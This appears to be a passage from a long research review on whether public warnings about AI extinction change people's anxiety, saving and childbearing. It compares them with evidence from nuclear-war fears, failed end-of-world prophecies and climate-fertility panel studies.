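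Such accounts would be rare at this stage even if many people had changed their plans. CNN published its article 20 days after Coxon's thread, too soon for most people to have made such a big decision, let alone told a reporter about it. A couple who stop using contraception sooner because they fear they have little time are unlikely to announce it. Someone who postpones having a child may not know for years whether she will still have one.

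### Researchers and students who changed their plans

Some people who issue the warnings have cited their expectations about AI as a reason not to save for retirement. Nate Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he was not putting money into his 401(k), an American workplace pension, because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, gave a partly different reason. He expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people were still around.

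Hendrycks's answer shows that someone with an empty pension account may be expecting abundance rather than despairing. A researcher could not tell from bank records alone which of the two men was more afraid.

Soares's decision makes it harder to dismiss his warnings as marketing, because he will be poorer in old age if he is wrong. It is evidence that he believes what he says, though not that he is right. Most people who hear him on a podcast will not respond the same way, because he has spent years on the arguments and is far more certain than someone who has just accepted a 10% risk.

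Bengio told the journalist Stephen Witt in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping while thinking about the future, according to a Fox News report on Witt's *New York Times* article. He was particularly afraid that an AI would design a lethal pathogen to eliminate humanity. This specific scenario may have been easier to picture at night than a probability. His experience supports a link between expecting catastrophe and sleeping badly, but he was drawing on his own understanding of AI, so it is weaker evidence of how his warnings affect members of the public who read them.

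Yudkowsky described his partner's fear in an article for *Time* in March 2023. She had written to him after GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did very well on a series of exams on the same day that her daughter lost a tooth. The combination briefly overwhelmed her. She worried that telling him would add to his own grief, but decided she would rather he knew. People who work on AI risk often have partners and friends who think about it too, which gives them someone to talk to but makes the subject hard to get away from.

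People can believe the arguments about extinction from AI for years before they feel afraid. Some people in the field have written that they had long understood the danger intellectually but became frightened only when AI began to improve quickly. Seeing new systems work was enough to frighten them, without any new warning.

A few students have left university. *Forbes* reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared AI would kill her before she graduated. She took a job as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Both took jobs connected with the danger, so they were trying to do something about it as well as judging that a degree would be worth little.

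In the same article, Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety group, said that if AI will automate a person's career by the end of the decade, each year at university takes a year from an already short career. A student could accept that argument and still think extinction very unlikely, so leaving university over AI doesn't by itself show that a student fears for their life. Students who leave with an offer from a research organisation also take a smaller risk than those who leave with nothing arranged.

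Others in the field recommend carrying on much as before. *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, a 2023 essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, advises readers to keep saving for retirement and to have children if they want them. Such plans are still worthwhile if the world survives, and giving them up can make life worse in the meantime. Soares and Mowshowitz both take the risk of extinction seriously but differ on retirement saving, which suggests that belief in the risk alone does little to determine what a person does.

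### Who gets interviewed and who was anxious before

Journalists choose people with a story to tell. The Fox News columnist who repeats Witt's account of Bengio notes that Meta's AI chief gives a much more hopeful view in the same article, but expects readers to remember "the guy who can't sleep". An editor has the same reason to choose Black over a parent who read Coxon's thread and thought about it only briefly.

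The number of vivid accounts is almost no guide to how common serious distress is. Suppose 50 million people saw the September warnings and one in 10,000 became seriously distressed. That would be 5,000 people, far more than reporters would need for every article on the subject. If one in ten became seriously distressed, there would be five million, but the articles might look much the same.

Therapists see an unrepresentative group too. Most of their clients were already distressed about something, and anxious people often worry about whatever is in the news. Thompson works in Silicon Valley, where many people build AI or compete with it for work. Reporters writing about AI anxiety are more likely to quote a therapist who has noticed it than one whose clients never bring it up. And if clinicians follow Jo's advice and ask every client how AI has affected their life, more clients will mention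 AI, even if no more of them are afraid.

The fear may also have started long before the warning. Ryan thinks that AI activates old beliefs such as "I'm not good enough", which implies that some clients would have suffered from them anyway. Black had spent a long time thinking about climate change. She may be no more anxious overall than she was five years ago if AI has replaced that worry, but the warning may have harmed her if it added a new worry to the old one. It isn't possible to tell which happened from her account of how she feels now.

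A therapist could test whether AI warnings are disturbing a client's sleep in much the same way that doctors test whether a new drug is causing a rash. Doctors can stop the drug to see whether the rash clears, then watch whether it returns if the patient takes the drug again. The therapist could ask the client to avoid AI news for two weeks. If she agrees, then sleeps better during those weeks and worse after the next widely shared warning, the warnings are probably part of the cause. If she sleeps badly throughout, the therapist should look for another explanation, though the client may still be thinking about what she read earlier.

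Clinics could also learn from their existing records. Many ask clients to fill in the seven-item anxiety questionnaire at regular intervals, so anyone in treatment before 8 September 2026 may have scores from before and after Coxon's thread. Researchers could compare the change that autumn with the change in the same months of earlier years, and check therapists' notes for clients who mentioned AI. These clients would not represent the public, but they would not have to remember how they felt before the warnings.

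## Fear of nuclear war and dated predictions of the end

It is too soon to know whether the AI warnings of 2026 will change how much people save or how many children they have. But people have feared nuclear war since 1945, and researchers have compared that fear with records of saving and births, and with surveys of mood. A few researchers have also studied people who were sure the world would end on a particular day that has since passed.

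### Saving and the threat of nuclear war

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* prints a "Doomsday Clock", which its editorial board sets closer to midnight when it thinks nuclear war has become more likely. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, compared the clock with American saving from 1948 to 1979. Households and firms saved about 10.2% of their income on average. After allowing for income, wealth and unemployment, Slemrod found that the saving rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower when the clock stood at two minutes to midnight, the most dangerous setting in those years, than when it stood at 12 minutes, the safest.

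The clock is a weak measure of public fear. It reflects the views of a few editors, who moved it only eight times in those 32 years, so Slemrod had few changes to study. The clock stood much further from midnight in the 1970s than in the 1950s, yet Americans saved no more. Slemrod argued that this was because a war would have killed more people by then, and he built a second index that also rose with the number of Soviet missiles and bombers. This index matched the saving figures better. But Soviet arsenals grew for decades, so an index that includes them could match anything that changed steadily over the same period. Slemrod did not regard the evidence as decisive.

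He also calculated that if the chance of dying in a nuclear war within about 30 years rose by ten percentage points, saving should in theory fall by between 0.8 and 3.1 points, depending on how willing people are to spend now instead of later. If everyone in a country accepted Hubinger's 10%, saving there might fall by a similar amount, provided people didn't also expect AI to make them richer or take their jobs.

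A second study, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988), used a direct measure of public belief. Gallup's affiliates had asked people in many countries to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from zero to ten. In 1986, 49% of Americans rated it five or more, compared with 15% of Japanese. Slemrod compared these answers with private saving in 20 rich countries from 1981 to 1984, controlling for income growth, the shares of young and old people, state pensions and how many older men still worked. Where ten percentage points more of the population thought the chance was at least even, private saving was 4.1 points lower. The published version (Slemrod, 1990) covers 19 countries and gives the same estimate.

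With so few countries, the result depends on how much weight each one gets. Slemrod gave large countries more weight. When he weighted all countries equally, the estimate fell to about 2.2 points and could easily have been due to chance. The result held when he left out the United States, where people were fearful and saved little. He does not report the same test for Japan, another large country, where people were much less fearful and saved a lot.

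The estimate is also suspiciously large. If an extra 10% of a country's people came to expect a world war and nobody else changed their behaviour, those people would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income to lower national saving by 4.1 points. Most of these countries saved between 10% and 20%. The effect may have been spread more widely, because other people could have become more afraid without reaching five out of ten. But countries where more people expected war probably also differed from the others in ways that affected saving.

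Later data from the United States support the same conclusion. The share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. By Slemrod's estimate, that drop should have raised private saving by about nine percentage points, but households saved a slightly smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983. Other changes in the economy could have hidden a small effect of fear, but they are unlikely to have hidden one that large.

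Better evidence comes from comparing individuals in the same economy. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, analysed telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less, relative to their current saving. These differences remained after controls for demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. In an earlier study, Russett and Miles Lackey had found no consistent link between fear of war and saving across several advanced countries, but among Americans who saved at all, those who feared war saved less.

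A pessimistic person may expect a war and also see little point in saving, without one belief causing the other. *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war* (Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger, 1987) found this kind of pessimism among 270 adolescents in the American Midwest. Those who felt most threatened by nuclear war were also gloomier about their own futures. Russett and Slemrod's psychological controls should remove some of the effect of pessimism, but only as far as a few telephone questions can measure it. Researchers could be more confident that fear of war reduces saving if the same people had saved more as their fear declined.

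### What adults believed, felt and did

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a chapter in a US Institute of Medicine volume on the medical implications of nuclear war, reviewed more than 50 studies. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans thought they would have a poor chance of surviving one. Fiske calculated that people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

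The people surveyed nevertheless said they seldom worried about nuclear war. When researchers asked how they felt about it, they mentioned fear and sadness, and 77% wanted both sides to freeze their arsenals. Few wrote to a politician, gave money or signed a petition, and Fiske's summary is "Most people do nothing." She compares them to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying from it but rarely thought about it and went on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was in denial.

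People who were more anxious about nuclear war also tended to have lower self-esteem, less support from others and more involvement with drugs. The fear may have made them more vulnerable, or people who were already struggling may have focused their anxiety on nuclear war. Therapists whose clients are afraid of AI face the same uncertainty about which came first.

In November 1983 American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath. It is the closest historical parallel to Coxon's thread, since a huge audience saw the same warning at once and researchers ran dozens of studies of the effects. Afterwards people thought about nuclear war more often and were more pessimistic about surviving one. Several studies also found more worry or hopelessness. The extra thoughts faded after several weeks, while the emotional effects lasted at least two weeks. The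 film did not measurably change how likely people thought a war was, what they thought about arms control or whether they believed they could influence events. Some people called anti-nuclear groups, mainly to ask for information.

People who had not watched the film changed in much the same way as viewers, apparently because the publicity reached everyone. A researcher who compared only viewers with non-viewers could therefore have concluded that the broadcast had no effect. Researchers studying the September 2026 warnings could make the same mistake.

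AI warnings may change people's beliefs more than the film did. Americans in 1983 had known about nuclear weapons for most or all of their lives, and they learned little from the film about the odds of a war. Someone who read Hubinger's post may never have heard an AI researcher estimate the probability of human extinction before.

The few people who did act fell into two groups. Anti-nuclear activists thought about the subject for several minutes a day and believed that citizens could prevent a war but not survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed the reverse, and they reported little worry even though they thought war was likely. This fits Witte's model, because both groups believed that something they could do would help. The survivalists' solution would be harder to apply to AI, because a cellar might protect a family from fallout, but few people would expect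 it to protect them from a hostile superintelligence.

### Teenagers' fears and the questions that measured them

Psychiatrists and teachers worried that the bomb was harming children. Beardslee (1986) reviewed the evidence in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, written for the same Institute of Medicine volume. He and the psychiatrist John Mack had questioned 1,143 American students between 1978 and 1980. Most were concerned about some aspect of the threat, and some were frightened. But the questionnaire covered only this threat, so the students knew what interested the researchers, and Beardslee acknowledged that this may have influenced their answers.

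Later researchers placed nuclear war among other subjects or waited to see whether young people would raise it themselves.

| Who answered | What researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6,851 people aged 12–18 in Finland | Their three main fears, in a survey about health habits | 81% named war |
| More than 1,000 school students in Toronto, 1984 | Their three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace |
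| 913 school students in California, 1983 | How much they worried about each of 20 things | Nuclear war came third, after a parent's death and bad grades |
| 356 high school students near Chicago, 1983–84 | What problems the world faced | About 20% raised nuclear war or nuclear energy |

Leading questions therefore can't account for all of the fear, though the share of young people who expressed it varied from a fifth to four-fifths. They also can't explain why it grew. Each year from 1976 to 1982, researchers led by Jerald Bachman asked more than 16,000 American high school seniors the same questions. The share of boys who said they often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% to 31%. By 1982, more than a third of all students agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind in their lifetime. Most also agreed that the human race had come through tough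 times before and would do so again.

In Toronto, 8% of students said they felt afraid or anxious about nuclear war almost every day. Twice as many, 16%, said they had sought counselling or advice about it at school, so some of them may have answered carelessly or counted an ordinary class discussion. The more fearful students were more likely to think they could influence politics, and they thought more about their own futures. In California, the most worried students scored better on questions about self-esteem and adjustment.

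None of the survey results in Beardslee's review covers nightmares or lost sleep. Clinicians had described individual children in distress, but no study had shown that the threat of nuclear war caused psychological disorders, and no large study had tried to. The psychiatrist Robert Coles interviewed children and thought that the fear was largely confined to upper-class families active in the anti-nuclear movement, and that some young people were only pretending to be concerned. But he didn't explain how he had chosen the children. Also, in Bachman's surveys, students who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did.

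There is even less evidence about plans to have children. When Gallup questioned 514 American teenagers in 1984, 49% said the possibility of nuclear war had influenced how they planned for the future, but that could include plans unrelated to children, such as where to live. A few of the 31 teenagers interviewed around Boston said they had decided not to have children because of the threat. These teenagers were not a representative sample, and people who rule out children at 16 often have them later.

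Those teenagers are now in their fifties, so researchers could find out how many children they had. Bachman's project, Monitoring the Future, has kept in touch with some of its former students into middle age. It could compare their beliefs about annihilation at 18 with their complete family histories four decades later. AI research has no prospective panel of this kind. Beardslee called for studies that follow young people over time, but research on responses to nuclear weapons has never become a steady programme. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause and colleagues, 2026), a review of work since the Cold War, found renewed interest but "not yet a coherent research community".

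### Births after the Cuban missile crisis

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. For six days many people thought they might soon die, until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the weapons. Children conceived that week were born around July 1963.

Raschky and Wang (2012), in *Reproductive Behaviour at the End of the World*, used difference-in-differences to test whether the Cuban missile crisis affected births. They compared the change in births in states that faced more danger with the change over the same period in states that faced less, to cancel out anything that affected the whole country equally. They judged danger by a state's distance from Cuba and its number of military installations, which were likely targets. The Dupuy Institute's *We Will Bury You, Part Dva* (2018) quotes their conclusion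 that the crisis had no effect on births on average, but that births surged in the more exposed states.

The 2012 version reports more births in states closer to Cuba, while the version that appeared in 2017, *Reproductive behaviour at the end of the world*, reports fewer births in states farther away. Both could describe the same gap, because the method measures how groups of states changed relative to each other and is less good at showing which group changed. Both versions also report more births where there were more military installations.

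Raschky and Wang also changed their interpretation. They first suggested that people who might soon die stop caring about the future and have more sex. They later added that people who expect to survive a catastrophe and live with its aftermath avoid having children. If that is right, a warning that AI will kill everyone might not discourage births the way a warning of famine or social collapse would.

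Any national effect on births would have been hard to see. About four million Americans were born in 1963, an average of about 79,000 a week. If the crisis had raised conceptions by 5% for one week, it would have added about 4,000 births, or a little over 1% of a month's total, spread over several weeks because pregnancies vary in length. Differences between states could also have other causes. Births follow different seasonal patterns in the South and the North, and the armed forces moved many servicemen that autumn, which would have separated some couples and reunited others.

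Studies of other sudden threats have found mixed effects on births. Raschky and Wang cite studies that found more births in Oklahoma County after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and in New York after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but fewer after warnings of severe storms. The extra births may mean that couples had more sex or took less care with contraception, not that anyone had changed her mind about wanting a family. These threats were also brief, whereas a woman might read about AI every week for three years.

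### Five dollars now or $500 after the end

Harold Camping, an American Christian broadcaster, predicted that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven that day, and everyone else would suffer on Earth until its destruction on 21 October. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including about 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

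The prediction gave economists an unusual chance to test whether people believed what they professed, because money would be useless to a believer after 21 May. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, waited outside Camping's Bible study meetings in California on 8 and 15 May and offered people a choice between $5 now and a larger sum in four weeks. Participants saw 50 amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every one they would rather have later than $5 now. Some of them then received a real payment based on their choices, decided by coin tosses and a random draw. They chose in private, so they had little reason to try to impress other members.

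For comparison, the researchers made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a Day of Judgment but set no date for it. The 29 Adventists typically wanted at least $7 to wait four weeks. Of Camping's 23 followers, one wanted at least $200, and the other 22 wanted $500 or refused every amount offered. If the two groups were otherwise equally patient, the typical follower must have been at least 98.6% sure that the world as we know it would end.

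The researchers also varied the chance that a participant's choice would count, from 6% to 50%, to see whether people believed less firmly when their belief was more likely to cost them money. Changing the odds made no clear difference, but with only 23 followers, the researchers could have missed an effect.

About half of the people the researchers approached declined after reading the consent form, and some thought the study was too much like gambling, or too much like work to do on the Sabbath. A believer might also have turned down $500 out of loyalty to his faith, even in private, and so looked more certain than he was. Still, the gap between $7 and $500 is very large. Several followers said they were making larger decisions on the same basis. News reports described believers who had emptied their bank accounts or were closing their businesses.

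The Adventists may be a better guide to how people respond to AI warnings. On average, they put the chance of Judgment Day in their own lifetime at about 40%. For someone with 40 years to live, that is about 1.3% a year, close to Hubinger's estimate of 10% per decade. This belief had no visible effect on a choice about the next four weeks, and a risk that small should have almost none. If a person would normally want $7 to wait four weeks, believing Hubinger's estimate should raise that amount by less than a cent, and believing Christiano's estimate of 10% for the coming year should raise it by about six cents.

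Some of Camping's followers kept believing after 21 May passed. Augenblick and colleagues collected 1,538 messages from an online forum for believers, from a month before the date to a month after. Within hours, members were proposing new times, such as midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed, someone pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time. Members kept proposing new times until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place. The Adventists have a similar history, since their church grew out of the Millerites, an American movement that expected the world to end in 1843 and then in 1844.

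### The dispute over *When Prophecy Fails*

Psychologists have usually explained such behaviour with the help of *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group undercover. They reported that its members had made little effort to win converts before the predicted date. When no saucer or flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world, and her followers began telling the press.

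Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. The members had given up too much to accept that they were wrong, so they supposedly looked for new believers whose agreement would reassure them. Charles Laughead, a doctor, had lost his job at a university health centre for promoting Martin's ideas. "I've given up just about everything," he told Riecken on the night the saucers failed to appear.

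Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, went through Festinger's papers, including a box only recently made available, and found that Martin and the Laugheads had sought followers long before December. They had published her messages in magazines, planned a book and tried to recruit students. The researchers heard Martin say that her job until the flood was to gather new followers. The surge in recruitment that the theory was meant to explain was therefore much smaller than the book claimed, if there was one at all.

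The researchers had also influenced the events they were observing. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he encouraged this. That night he ridiculed Martin's first attempt to explain the failure, walked out, and begged Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead answered with his speech about having given up everything. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his faith had returned, and Martin wrote the message about the world being spared. Another observer invented a dream about a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation of her prophecy.

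Kelly also argues that the group soon abandoned its beliefs, but his evidence for this is more mixed. The group broke up within weeks, and none of the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings defends the prediction. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Kelly treats these remarks as backing down, but they could equally be attempts to explain the failure away, as Festinger's theory predicts. Martin and the Laugheads also kept believing in messages from aliens for years. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a reply on the website LessWrong, adds that the psychologists may be the best example of their own theory, since they responded to disappointing evidence by promoting their idea more vigorously.

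Other groups have seldom behaved as Festinger predicted. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions did not increase efforts to win converts, and in some cases reduced them. The scholars of religion Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson concluded from their reviews that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that historians mostly hear about the survivors, and that several of the groups on their lists had collapsed.

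A failed prediction can still do lasting harm to people who acted on it. Laughead's sister feared that he was neglecting his children, and a court took charge of the youngest while it considered whether he was insane. He didn't regain his job or his reputation after the predicted flood failed to arrive.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI warnings most resemble warnings of nuclear war. In both cases, some of the people raising the alarm helped to build the technology, and the public can't check their estimates or do much alone to reduce the danger. Experts also disagree in public about how serious the danger is. If people respond to AI as they did to the bomb, a widely seen warning will make them think and worry more for a few weeks, most will then carry on as before, and a few will become activists.

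Fear of AI is less like fear of nuclear war in its effects on saving and births. Some people expect AI to make them rich, which nobody expected of nuclear war, so warnings about AI could either increase or decrease saving. People who put off a decision during the Cuban missile crisis could also return to it when the crisis ended, but worried readers are unlikely to hear an announcement that the danger from AI has passed.

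Unlike most people who hear AI warnings, Camping's followers were certain and had a date. Coxon's "before 2030" and Christiano's "next 3 years" sound like deadlines, and some listeners may treat them that way, perhaps by putting off a pregnancy until 2030. But Christiano gave only a probability, so if no takeover has happened by November 2029, that won't show he was wrong. He could reasonably give a similar warning about the following three years.

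Most people also read Coxon's thread without belonging to any group that shared his view. Camping's followers had weekly meetings, a radio station and a forum where others were ready with a new date. AI safety researchers are the nearest equivalent. Some have stopped saving for retirement and have colleagues and friends who also expect a catastrophe. Unlike Camping's followers, they usually give probabilities and argue about them openly. But if 2030 passes safely, they will be under more pressure than the general public to explain why, and more of the people around them will be doing the same.

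## Climate fears and the decision to have children

Researchers who studied the fear of nuclear war seldom checked whether frightened people went on to have children, but those who study climate change and pessimism about the future have begun to. They have followed childless adults for years and found only a modest link between such worries and births, or no clear link, even though many young people say that climate change makes them hesitate to have a child.

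### What the most quoted surveys found

One widely quoted survey, published in 2020, covered 607 Americans aged 27 to 45. The researchers recruited them through the social media pages of climate activists and organisations, and accepted only people who were alarmed about climate change and already connected it with their decisions about children. *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?* (Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood, 2024) reports that about 60% of the respondents were very or extremely concerned about the carbon footprint of having a child. Some 96% were that concerned about how their children, real or hypothetical, would fare in a changed climate.

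A sample like this can show what very worried people think about and which of their reasons matters more to them. About a quarter of the participants had children, so someone can be alarmed and still become a parent. The sample can't show how common the worry is, because the screening questions excluded almost everyone who didn't share it. It also can't show whether worry reduces births, because that would require a comparison with people who weren't worried.

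*Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) has a much broader sample of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, with 1,000 in each of ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and the United States. About 40% said climate change made them hesitant to have children. Someone who is hesitant at 17 has not made a decision, and most people that age don't expect to have a child for years. Hickman and colleagues also began by asking how worried people were that climate change "threatens people and the planet", so participants were already thinking about the threat when they reached the question about children.

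*Parents, children and climate change* (Hamilton, 2025) reports a survey of almost 2,000 Australian adults, chosen to represent the population. Only 226 of them had no children and were considering having one. Of these, 44% said climate change did not make them hesitant at all, 28% were slightly hesitant, 18% moderately and 10% very. A journalist could truthfully report that climate change makes 56% of prospective parents hesitate, or that it makes 10% very hesitant. Among women, 40% were moderately or very hesitant, compared with 17% of men. The group included only about 110 women, so the true figure for women could plausibly be from 31% to 49%.

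Another 540 childless people were not considering having children. Climate change had played no part in this for 58% of them, and had been at least moderately important for 28%. The question, "How important has climate change been in your decision to not have children?", mentioned no other reason, so people could not say that money had mattered more. It also implied that they had made a decision, though some may never have met the right partner.

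Hamilton expects climate fears to make Australia's birth rate fall faster. The survey can't support that forecast, since nobody knows how many hesitant people will have children anyway. In the same survey, 47% of parents were very or extremely concerned about what climate change would do to their children. Some will have become worried only after their children were born, but others presumably had children despite being worried.

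### Fear for the child and concern about emissions

People who connect climate change with having children usually fear that a child would suffer in a hotter, more dangerous world, that the child would add to emissions, or both. Powdthavee and colleagues quote an estimate that having one fewer child saves 58.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 2.4 tonnes for living without a car. The 58.6-tonne figure depends heavily on how researchers count the emissions of later generations, but it has helped persuade some people that having a child is an environmental decision.

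Climate change can deter people from having children because they fear for the child's future or because they worry about the child's carbon footprint. Only the first reason applies to AI, since having a baby doesn't make a superintelligence more dangerous. Climate studies that combine the two reasons may therefore overstate how much fear of AI would affect decisions about having children.

The two reasons could also affect family size differently. Someone concerned about emissions can have one child instead of three, while someone who fears for a child's life has a reason to have none. Powdthavee and colleagues describe a study of American adolescents in which those who wanted the government to deal with environmental problems also wanted fewer children on average, mainly because fewer of them wanted large families. This pattern fits concern about emissions better than fear for a child's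 life.

Even fear for the child differs somewhat between climate change and AI. People who worry about the climate mostly imagine a child living for decades in worse conditions, whereas extinction from AI would end the child's life, perhaps after some happy years. Raschky and Wang suggested a similar distinction to explain births after the Cuban missile crisis.

### From hesitation to a birth

Most research on climate and children measures only what people say they want. According to Population Connection's *How is climate change affecting family size decisions?*, a review published in 2023 covered 13 studies of desires and intentions, and 12 of them linked stronger environmental concern to a weaker wish for children. Population Connection campaigns on population growth, so it has an interest in the result. The article quotes the reviewers' conclusion that "many people are choosing to forgo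 childbearing" or having fewer children, but studies of desires and intentions can't show that anyone has done so.

A count of 12 to one also doesn't show how large the effects are, and some of the studies are very small. One of the earliest surveyed 139 Canadian students. Gordon's British survey found no clear link between climate beliefs and family size, and a study using a large European survey found no significant link between climate concern and the number of children people intended to have. *The Impact of Climate Change Awareness on Fertility Intentions in Palestinian Society* cites a Swedish study of 98 people in which awareness of climate change did not influence intentions to have children. In China, young people who were seriously worried about the climate still ranked it far below income and the cost of raising children as an influence on their plans.

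In some places, people respond in the opposite way. The Border Telegraph reports that in countries such as Zambia, people worried about supporting their families wanted more children, because children help with household work.

People who are hesitant about having children may still have them later, and people who want children may end up without them. Peters, Striessnig and colleagues (2023) note in *Too Worried about the Environment to Have Children?* that intentions to have children can predict births poorly over short periods but predict them better over a lifetime. Intentions are still among the strongest predictors researchers have. A fall in intentions after the AI warnings would therefore be worth taking seriously, but nobody could convert it directly into a number of missing births.

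### Following Dutch adults until they became parents

*Societal Pessimism and the Transition to Parenthood* (Ivanova and Balbo, 2024) uses data from LISS, a prospective panel of Dutch households recruited from a random sample of addresses. Panel members answer questions online every month. When they join, they rate how life will be for the coming generation in 18 respects, from much worse than today to much better. The questions cover relationships, finances, social mobility, paid work, well-being and the physical environment.

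Ivanova and Balbo averaged 15 of these answers into a score from 1 to 7, with 7 the most pessimistic. They left out the three answers about the physical environment because people rated their own future and the next generation's very similarly on those questions. A version of the score that included them gave similar results. The main score therefore measures general pessimism about things like jobs and relationships. The fuller version also includes concern about the environment, but neither version covers extinction.

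The researchers then selected women under 40 and men under 45 who had no children when they joined and had answered at least two yearly questionnaires about their families. This left 1,807 people with an average age of 24. They were in the study for about six yearly questionnaires on average, and 262 became parents. For each year, Ivanova and Balbo estimated the chance that a childless person would become a parent, given their pessimism score from the first questionnaire. They adjusted for age, sex, education, year of joining and whether the person had a partner a year earlier.

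Each extra point of pessimism was associated with about one-sixth lower odds of becoming a parent in any given year (95% confidence interval 5% to 27% lower). Ivanova and Balbo estimate that a woman with a partner and of average age for the sample has a 15% chance of becoming a mother in a given year if she thinks the next generation will have a much better life than people today, 9% if she expects no change and 6% if she expects a much worse one.

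Few people are at either extreme. The average score was almost exactly in the middle, and if scores follow a bell curve, about seven in ten people were within a point of the average. A woman one point more pessimistic than the middle would have about a 7.6% chance of becoming a mother each year, instead of 9%. If those chances stayed the same for five years, 33% of these more pessimistic women would become mothers, compared with 38% of women in the middle.

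A difference of that size would be hard to see in national birth figures. If a year of alarming news made one in ten childless adults a point more pessimistic, and that pessimism did reduce births, first births would fall by about 1.5%.

In *Future fears*, Ivanova and Balbo (2024) found that pessimism about the next generation was only weakly related to depressive feelings (a correlation of 0.11) and to emotional stability (−0.09). The result also held when they adjusted for depression and satisfaction with personal finances, which suggests that the pessimism was not just a sign of depression or a nervous temperament. In 2020 they also asked some panel members about their own future. These people expected a better future for themselves than for the next generation, so they were not simply describing their own prospects.

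It is less clear which kind of pessimism matters, because the estimates for all five areas were too close together to separate reliably. Ivanova and Balbo conclude that worries about money and work mainly drive the result, with some role for worries about relationships. The link was statistically significant only in those areas.

The panel also does not show how many of the pessimists will remain childless, because many were still in their twenties or thirties when the study ended. Ivanova and Balbo measured pessimism only once, so they could not check whether people who became more hopeful were then more likely to have a child.

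### British and German panels

Powdthavee and colleagues followed 1,972 childless British adults for six years, starting in 2012–14, and about 24% had a child in that time. They measured people's green habits, such as taking public transport, flying less and buying recycled paper, separately from their opinions about climate change, including whether they expected a major environmental disaster soon.

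People whose habits were one standard deviation greener than average were 2.8 percentage points less likely to have a child. The link with opinions about climate change was weaker, at 0.9 points, and could easily be due to chance. The plausible range for opinions runs from 2.7 points fewer births to 0.9 points more, so the link could be about as strong as the one for habits. Habits predicted births in this analysis, although opinions are the closer measure of fear of a catastrophe. People with very green habits may be acting on concern about emissions, or they may prefer an independent life without a car or a child.

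The best-known figure from this study is that someone unconcerned about green behaviour is about 50% more likely to have a child than a committed environmentalist. It is based on estimated chances of 29% for people two standard deviations below the average level of concern and 19% for people two above it. Only 58 of the 1,972 participants were that far from the average.

In Germany, Peters and colleagues used a panel survey that has measured worry about the environment every year since 1984. They first grouped 833 people who had been followed to at least age 40 by the answer each gave most often between ages 16 and 23. Those who had been very concerned were about as likely as the others to be parents by 40. The researchers then followed 6,730 childless people from age 20 or younger, 1,476 of whom had a first child. People who reported major concern became parents over the next year at a rate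 about 7% lower than that of others, a difference that chance could explain.

People born before 1970 were an exception, as those with major concerns had a first-birth rate 27% lower than those who were less worried. Many of this group had been teenagers at the time of the Chernobyl disaster and the public alarm about dying forests. Peters and colleagues suggest that a frightening event in youth may affect births years later, but they tested several age groups and found the lower birth rate in only one. Among people born since 1990, the worried may have had slightly more children, although there were too few births to be sure. The 2025 journal version by Peters and colleagues uses the same German panel.

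By contrast, another analysis of the German panel linked worries about environmental protection, climate change and peace to a lower chance of having children, even after adjusting for personality and political attitudes. The results evidently depend partly on how researchers group the worries and which people they include.

| Panel study | People followed | What they were asked about | Link with having a first child |
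|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanova and Balbo, Netherlands | 1,807, with 262 first births | The next generation's future | Odds about a sixth lower per point of pessimism |
| Powdthavee and colleagues, Britain | 1,972, with about 470 first births | Green habits | 2.8 percentage points lower per standard deviation |
| Powdthavee and colleagues, Britain | The same people | Opinions about climate change | 0.9 points lower, possibly chance |
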